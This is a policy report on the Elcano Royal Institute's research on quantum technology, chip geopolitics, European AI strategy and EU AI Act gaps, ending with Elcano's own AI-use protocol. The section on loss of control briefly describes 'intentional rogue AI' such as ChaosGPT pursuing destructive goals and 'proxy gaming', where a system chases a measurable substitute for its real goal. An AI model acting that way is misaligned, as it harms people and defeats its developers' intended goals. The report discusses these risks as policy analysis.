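- Quantum computing could solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot, but today's machines are unstable and can do only simple calculations.
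- Quantum communications protect data during transmission. The authors also include new encryption, which runs on ordinary computers, that can resist attacks by quantum ones.
- Quantum sensing measures magnetic fields, gravity, time and other quantities very precisely. Some products, such as quantum clocks, are already on the market.

Jorge Ricart and her co-authors argue mainly that Europe has the science and public money in quantum technology but too little private investment. For 2021–2027 they put public funding at €15.3 billion in China and €10.9 billion in the EU and its member states, with the United States third. European start-ups attracted only 5% of private funding, against 50% for American ones. None of the ten companies that invested most in quantum computing came from the EU. Europe was still slightly ahead of China in research, with 24.3% of authors on leading publications.

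In Spain they found that national and regional governments were running separate programmes, most of them in computing and communications.

| Programme | Public funding | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum Spain (2022–2026) | €60 million | Computing |
| National communications plan (2022–2024) | €73.5 million | Communications |
| Aerospace programme (2024–2026) | €125 million | Satellite communications |
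| Basque Country (2022–2026) | About €120 million | Research, talent and computing |
| Galicia (2021–2025) | €154 million | Computing and communications |

Arizaga and colleagues want Spain to invest heavily in a few areas instead. They favour quantum sensing because it is closest to the market and has so many uses that no single technology is likely to dominate. They propose that Spain build a laboratory for quantum chips, initially for detection devices, and use public purchasing in health and defence to create early demand. Their 12 proposals also include closer coordination between regional, national and European programmes, and a common EU position on export controls.

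Some of their own figures complicate the case for sensing. They cite an estimate that computing will account for nearly 90% of the market's growth. They respond that such forecasts are very long-term, and that studies of the next five years project faster growth in sensing and communications. But rightly or wrongly, investors did not treat sensing as the safer choice. Between 2022 and 2023, investment in sensing start-ups fell from 262 million to 26 million, while investment in computing start-ups stayed near $1.3 billion.

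Three of the five authors work for Tecnalia, which could also gain from their central recommendation. They list it among Spain's main organisations in quantum sensing, along with Indra, another member of Elcano's board. The arguments about risk and market structure may still be right, but an assessment by researchers with no stake in sensing would be more convincing.

Elcano and Tecnalia presented the paper in Madrid on 4 April 2025. Less than three weeks later, the government announced Spain's first quantum strategy, worth €808 million, according to SINC's *España anuncia 800 millones para su primera Estrategia de Tecnologías Cuánticas* (2025). Casadomo (2025) reported that the strategy would build on Spain's strengths in communications and encryption, and pursue sensing because it is close to market and has both civilian and military uses.

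This matches part of the paper's reasoning. But the government had promised the strategy in early 2024, and three weeks was too short for the paper to have shaped it. Outside experts had helped prepare the strategy, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Estrategia de Tecnologías Cuánticas de España 2025-2030* (2025). It is unclear whether any of the paper's authors were among them.

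### PromethEUs and later posts

Elcano takes part in PromethEUs, a digital policy network of southern European think tanks. Jorge Ricart's biography lists three of the network's events in 2024: two conferences, one on the digital priorities of the new EU mandate and one on the single market and competitiveness, and a workshop on digital transformation in southern Europe. Three days before the European elections that June, Jorge Ricart (2024) wrote that the top priority for the next mandate would be a common European approach to innovative digital technologies.

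Besides her fellowship at Elcano, Jorge Ricart is an Associate Research Fellow at the Brussels think tank CEPS and directs European affairs and the Brussels office at Adigital, the Spanish association for the digital economy, according to her undated CEPS biography. She also has an unpaid seat for 2024–2027 on the advisory council of CDTI, Spain's public agency for financing innovation.

The 2021 ARI and the two 2022 papers appear to predate her post at Adigital, because their bylines describe her first as a Fulbright scholar and then as an Elcano analyst. The 2023 commentary, the 2024 article and the quantum paper could have come before or after she joined Adigital, since her start date is unclear. The quantum paper identifies her only as an Elcano researcher. Her Elcano biography does not mention Adigital either, although, as an industry association, it has a direct interest in the EU digital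 policy she writes about.

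## How did AI enter the agenda, and what do the analysts say about it?

Elcano's early papers on AI were mostly about power and rivalry between states. By 2025 its researchers were mainly asking how Europe could catch up with the United States and China. They write most about competitiveness, regulation and dependence on foreign technology, and very little about whether people can keep control of AI systems.

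### AI work from 2018 to 2026

Blanco and Cohen (2018) argued in a July ARI that AI could redistribute power between states, and that the largest powers were already racing to lead it. They expected both opportunities and risks for political, economic, physical and cyber security. In October 2019 Elcano published Corneliu Bjola's *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In the second half of 2020, three issues of the CIBER elcano bulletin covered synthetic media as a weapon and the use of AI in cybersecurity.

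Regulation became a theme while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The institute's topic page on AI, *Inteligencia artificial*, lists ten titles, six of them about the EU, including an update on the draft law and a piece on Spain's 2023 presidency of the EU Council. Others cover the middle class and the work of intelligence analysts. The titles are undated, so they can't be counted by year.

In April 2024 Elcano published *La geopolítica de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés, 2024), a full policy paper on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The paper starts from competition between the great powers and examines the EU's role in it.

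The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the subject new urgency early in 2025, when it released models that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost. That February, Elcano held a meeting on the consequences with Claudio Feijoó, a professor of technology diplomacy in Madrid. Over the rest of the year, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Memoria 2025*, its researchers analysed the main European responses:

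- the AI Continent Action Plan, the EU's general programme for computing power, data, skills and rules;
- InvestAI, a scheme to finance AI;
- AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to computing power;
- EuroStack, a proposal for digital infrastructure under European control.

The analysts recommended a European approach distinct from those of Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, and treated a secure European "stack", the layers of technology from chips to software, as the basis of strategic autonomy. Elcano's economists asked whether American technology shares were in a bubble. They found that the market was expensive and depended on expectations about AI, but they saw no clear signs of a general bubble.

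AI is still one subject among many. The Elcano Royal Institute's English-language list for *Technology and economics* has nine entries from late October 2025 to mid-April 2026. Two are about AI and three are about immigration and the labour market.

Some of the researchers' work on AI appears elsewhere. In April 2026 the Fundación Pablo Iglesias published *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general* (Bedia and Arnal, 2026), by Judith Arnal and Manuel Bedia, a vice-rector at the University of Zaragoza. They seek a European "third way" in governing general-purpose AI, much like the separate approach that Elcano had recommended. Arnal also contributed to Elcano's yearly outlook, *España en el mundo en 2026*, which Molina and del Amo (2026) coordinated. So did Darío García de Viedma and Paula Oliver Llorente, who wrote the institute's two main AI papers of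 early 2026.

### Dependence on American chips

The Elcano Royal Institute published García de Viedma's paper *Pax Silica* in January 2026. Pax Silica is a US-led alliance on semiconductors and the AI systems that run on them. Its founding members signed a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025. The declaration is not binding and contains no new policy, so García de Viedma treats it as a political message and tries to work out what the US meant by it.

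García de Viedma argues that the United States now cares most about the most advanced chips and will sell older ones more freely. His main evidence is Washington's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Until then, the best Nvidia model they could legally import was the weaker H20. Under this policy, which he calls a "moving gap", China gets a chip once its successor is on the way, and the sales help pay for the next generation. The Biden administration at first wanted a lead of four to five years, and he puts the present lead at six to 18 months.

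García de Viedma also calls the H200 decision a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company needs foreign revenue because its largest American customers are designing their own chips. If Nvidia's interests explain the decision, it is weaker evidence of a deliberate doctrine. The shrinking lead is also hard to reconcile with a plan to keep China permanently behind. García de Viedma rejects one common defence of the sales, that they make China dependent on Nvidia's software, because he says Chinese developers combine chips from different suppliers and can switch within months.

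His paper also divides the world into allies and clients. Allies help to build the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis. Clients can buy chips and AI models, but on American terms. India and most of Southeast Asia are outside the alliance because, in his view, they have no leading-edge capability at any critical stage of production. He sees a risk for Washington that these countries will buy Chinese hardware and adapt their systems to it.

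A non-binding declaration cannot guarantee anyone priority, which weakens this part of the argument. But the United States had already shown that it could enforce such a hierarchy. It made ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for chip-printing machines, stop selling its advanced equipment to China, and it pressed South Korean firms to restrict sales of memory chips.

García de Viedma argues that countries also have a financial reason to join. None can finance a complete supply chain alone, which is why the alliance includes financial centres such as Singapore and the United Kingdom. British companies raised $23.6 billion in venture capital in 2025, as much as companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined. But China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and he expects some dependence on China to last for at least a decade. *Pax Silica*, an analysis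 by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, also counts refining among the alliance's main weaknesses.

Byrappa and colleagues disagree with García de Viedma about who belongs to Pax Silica. He lists the Netherlands as a member and the EU as a guest, and concludes that Washington prefers to deal with European governments one at a time. They describe the Netherlands as a non-signatory. The membership was also changing at the time. Kara (2026), in *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'*, reports that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in early January. If the Dutch had not signed, their place in the alliance is weak evidence for García de Viedma's conclusion. The export limits on ASML would be better evidence, because Washington agreed them with the Netherlands and not with the EU.

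García de Viedma blames Europe's weak position partly on its own governments. The EU's 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030, but member states competed for factories. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for a plant that was never built. He wants the EU to form alliances with large and middle powers and to prepare for more modular and efficient chips.

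His forecast depends on how AI develops. If the best models keep getting larger and more expensive, one or two powers will dominate the chip industry. If progress slows and ordinary models become good enough for most uses, the ability to make chips quickly and cheaply will matter more, which would favour China and its neighbours.

### A cheaper route for Europe

Faÿçal Hafied had already proposed that Europe compete on efficiency. His article *EU can be relevant in AI through frugal development* (Hafied, 2025) appeared in the Spanish outlet Agenda Pública a few weeks after DeepSeek's success caused Nvidia's shares to fall by 17%. Hafied is a financial adviser to European technology companies and wrote an Elcano report on a deep-tech strategy for Spain.

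Hafied concludes from the low cost of Chinese models that success in AI does not depend only on having the most and the best chips. He says DeepSeek's V3 cost $6 million and used 2,000 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 cost about ten times as much and used 16,000. Chinese engineers kept costs and chip use down by improving known methods. For example, they sent each task only to the relevant parts of a model, used less precise arithmetic where they could, and trained small models to imitate larger ones (distillation).

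He then lists what holds Europe back:

- It has no digital giants of its own, so even a leading start-up such as France's Mistral relies on American cloud services. Hafied sees this as a loss of technological sovereignty.
- The EU has 24 official languages, which leaves less training data for each.
- Private investors, especially pension funds, put much less into start-ups than in the United States.
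- The EU regulates AI more strictly than its competitors do.

Europe could try to overcome these problems with money. Hafied's reference for this is Mario Draghi's plan to invest €750–800 billion a year, about 4% of the EU's output, financed by common debt. The frugal alternative is to develop chips for inference (running models after training), build new software for them and share the cost of research.

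The cost comparison is weaker than it looks because Hafied does not separate the cost of training a model from the cost of the research that came before it, and he treats a model's size, measured in parameters, as a sign of its performance. American companies can also use efficient methods, with many more chips, and distillation needs a stronger model to copy. Europe could therefore adopt these methods, spend less and still remain behind.

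Hafied wants Europe to win part of the market for inference, where Nvidia faces more competition than in training. This is a more realistic aim than European leadership, which he does not promise, but it deals mainly with the shortage of capital and computing power. The language problem would remain, and the plan needs close coordination between governments, which García de Viedma found lacking in Europe's chip policy.

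### Too much regulation, or too little?

Elcano's authors disagree about the EU AI Act. Hafied thinks it puts Europe at a disadvantage and will have less influence abroad than the EU's data protection law, because companies can use different algorithms for the European market. According to another title on the institute's topic page, the danger to European AI is the implementation of the rules, not the rules themselves. Oliver Llorente argues that the Act fails to cover serious risks.

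In her February 2026 Elcano paper, *Risk without borders*, Oliver Llorente tests whether the Act could serve as a model for other countries. EU policymakers had hoped for this "Brussels effect", in which others adopt EU rules because of the size of the European market. Oliver Llorente reasons that a law can be a good model only if it covers the gravest risks. She checks the Act against nine kinds of malicious use, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm.

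| Coverage in the AI Act | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Biological and chemical weapons; AI agents built to be destructive; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |
| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud; cyberattacks |
| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

Many of the gaps are intentional. Using a biological weapon or defrauding someone was already a crime, so EU lawmakers saw no need to ban it again. Other EU laws deal with online platforms, product security and the power of large digital companies. Military systems are outside the Act because defence is a national responsibility.

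Oliver Llorente accepts that this makes sense within Europe, but objects that a country that copies the Act does not get the other laws with it. She adds that the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, and that companies must guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase with many possible meanings. She considers criminal law a weak substitute because AI makes harmful acts easier and more tempting.

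Her assumption about why countries copy laws is open to doubt. She writes that India is interested in the Act's risk-based approach, human oversight, data protection standards and central authority, none of which depends on full coverage of malicious use. Most countries also have their own laws against fraud and violence, so the Act's gaps may matter less than she suggests in her table of risks. She limits her claim to foreign policymakers who care about AI safety, and acknowledges that others will look at whether the Act works and how it affects industry.

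The Act may also be stronger in practice than the count of covered and uncovered risks suggests. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must manage "systemic risks", a broad duty that can extend to biological weapons or cyberattacks. Oliver Llorente mentions this duty but considers it too generic. How much protection it gives will depend on enforcement.

She recommends testing the Act against other lists of risks, using its periodic reviews to fill the gaps, and telling foreign partners openly that they cannot adopt it as it stands.

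### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

When Oliver Llorente wrote, the EU was considering the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital rules. She warned that it would delay safeguards and narrow the Act, and she saw no sign that lawmakers were hurrying, though they had to finish before August 2026. Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

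| Subject | Oliver Llorente's concern in February 2026 | The law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | A delay of up to 18 months | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Marking of AI-generated content | A transition period | Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |
| Registration of systems that do narrow tasks | An exemption | Providers must still register, but with less information |
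| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | No ban in the Act | A ban on AI systems that generate them |

Her warning about delay was correct. The rules for listed high-risk uses, which include most high-risk uses outside regulated products, will take effect 16 months later than planned. The full test of the Act that she was waiting for therefore cannot begin until 2028. The delay matters less for malicious use than for other risks because the high-risk rules covered little of it.

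She was only partly right to fear a narrower Act. The ban on sexual images fills one of the most serious gaps she identified. It applies to systems made to produce such material, and to others that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Commission's proposal did not include the ban. The Council and Parliament added it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

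The ban also clarifies "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in this one area, because the European Union lists possible safeguards, such as filtering outputs and training models to refuse requests. The Act still does not cover private individuals who make such images for personal use, though criminal law may apply to them.

The new law does not close the gaps on autonomous weapons or corporate power, but it strengthens the Commission's AI Office, which will supervise many systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI within very large online platforms. This could help address personalised persuasion, which Oliver Llorente found poorly regulated by both the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms.

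The EU's reasons for the delay support the view that implementation was the main problem. Technical standards were late, and member states had not set up their supervisory systems in time. The Commission wanted to tie the new deadlines to the standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. This gives companies more certainty, but they may have to comply before the standards are ready.

### Loss of control and alignment

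Elcano's analysts have written little about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or about alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. When they write about security, they usually mean threats from other states, criminals or supply disruptions.

Oliver Llorente comes closest with the "intentional rogue AI", one of her nine risks. This is an autonomous system, such as ChaosGPT, that someone gives destructive goals, so it does what its maker wanted. She mentions unintentional rogue AIs only as a subject for further study, because she chose to study deliberate harm. Her example is "proxy gaming", in which a system pursues a measurable substitute for its real goal. No companion paper deals with accidental harm.

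She also argues that competition between states and companies pushes safety aside and makes binding rules more important. Hafied mentions that American and Chinese deregulation could worsen job losses, manipulation and breaches of intellectual property. García de Viedma discusses the race almost entirely in terms of who leads and who depends on whom. An institute of international affairs does not need to do technical alignment research, but how rival governments could agree on limits to dangerous systems is well within its field.

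### Elcano's rules for its own use of AI

In February 2026 the institute approved a protocol for using AI in research and publications. The institute's president, José Juan Ruiz, describes it in the *Memoria 2025* as probably the first formal framework of its kind at a Spanish think tank. The protocol has four principles: constant human supervision, careful checking of data and references, full transparency with readers, and strict protection of confidential information.

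From 2026, every Elcano publication is supposed to include a declaration of how its authors used AI. The declaration covers how much AI contributed to each stage of the work (data, bibliography, modelling, drafting and visualisation).

Supervision has two levels, intended to ensure that the main intellectual contribution comes from the human author. Researchers first check their own work, and a committee on the responsible use of AI then reviews it. Ruiz presents AI as a support for critical thinking, never a substitute for expert judgement.

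The system relies heavily on authors' honesty, because a committee cannot easily tell how much of a finished text AI produced. References are easier to check, since a reviewer can look up each source. It is unclear who sits on the committee, whether it examines every publication before release, and what happens if an author makes a false declaration. At the 2025 rate of publication, it would have to review more than six texts a week to examine each one in full.
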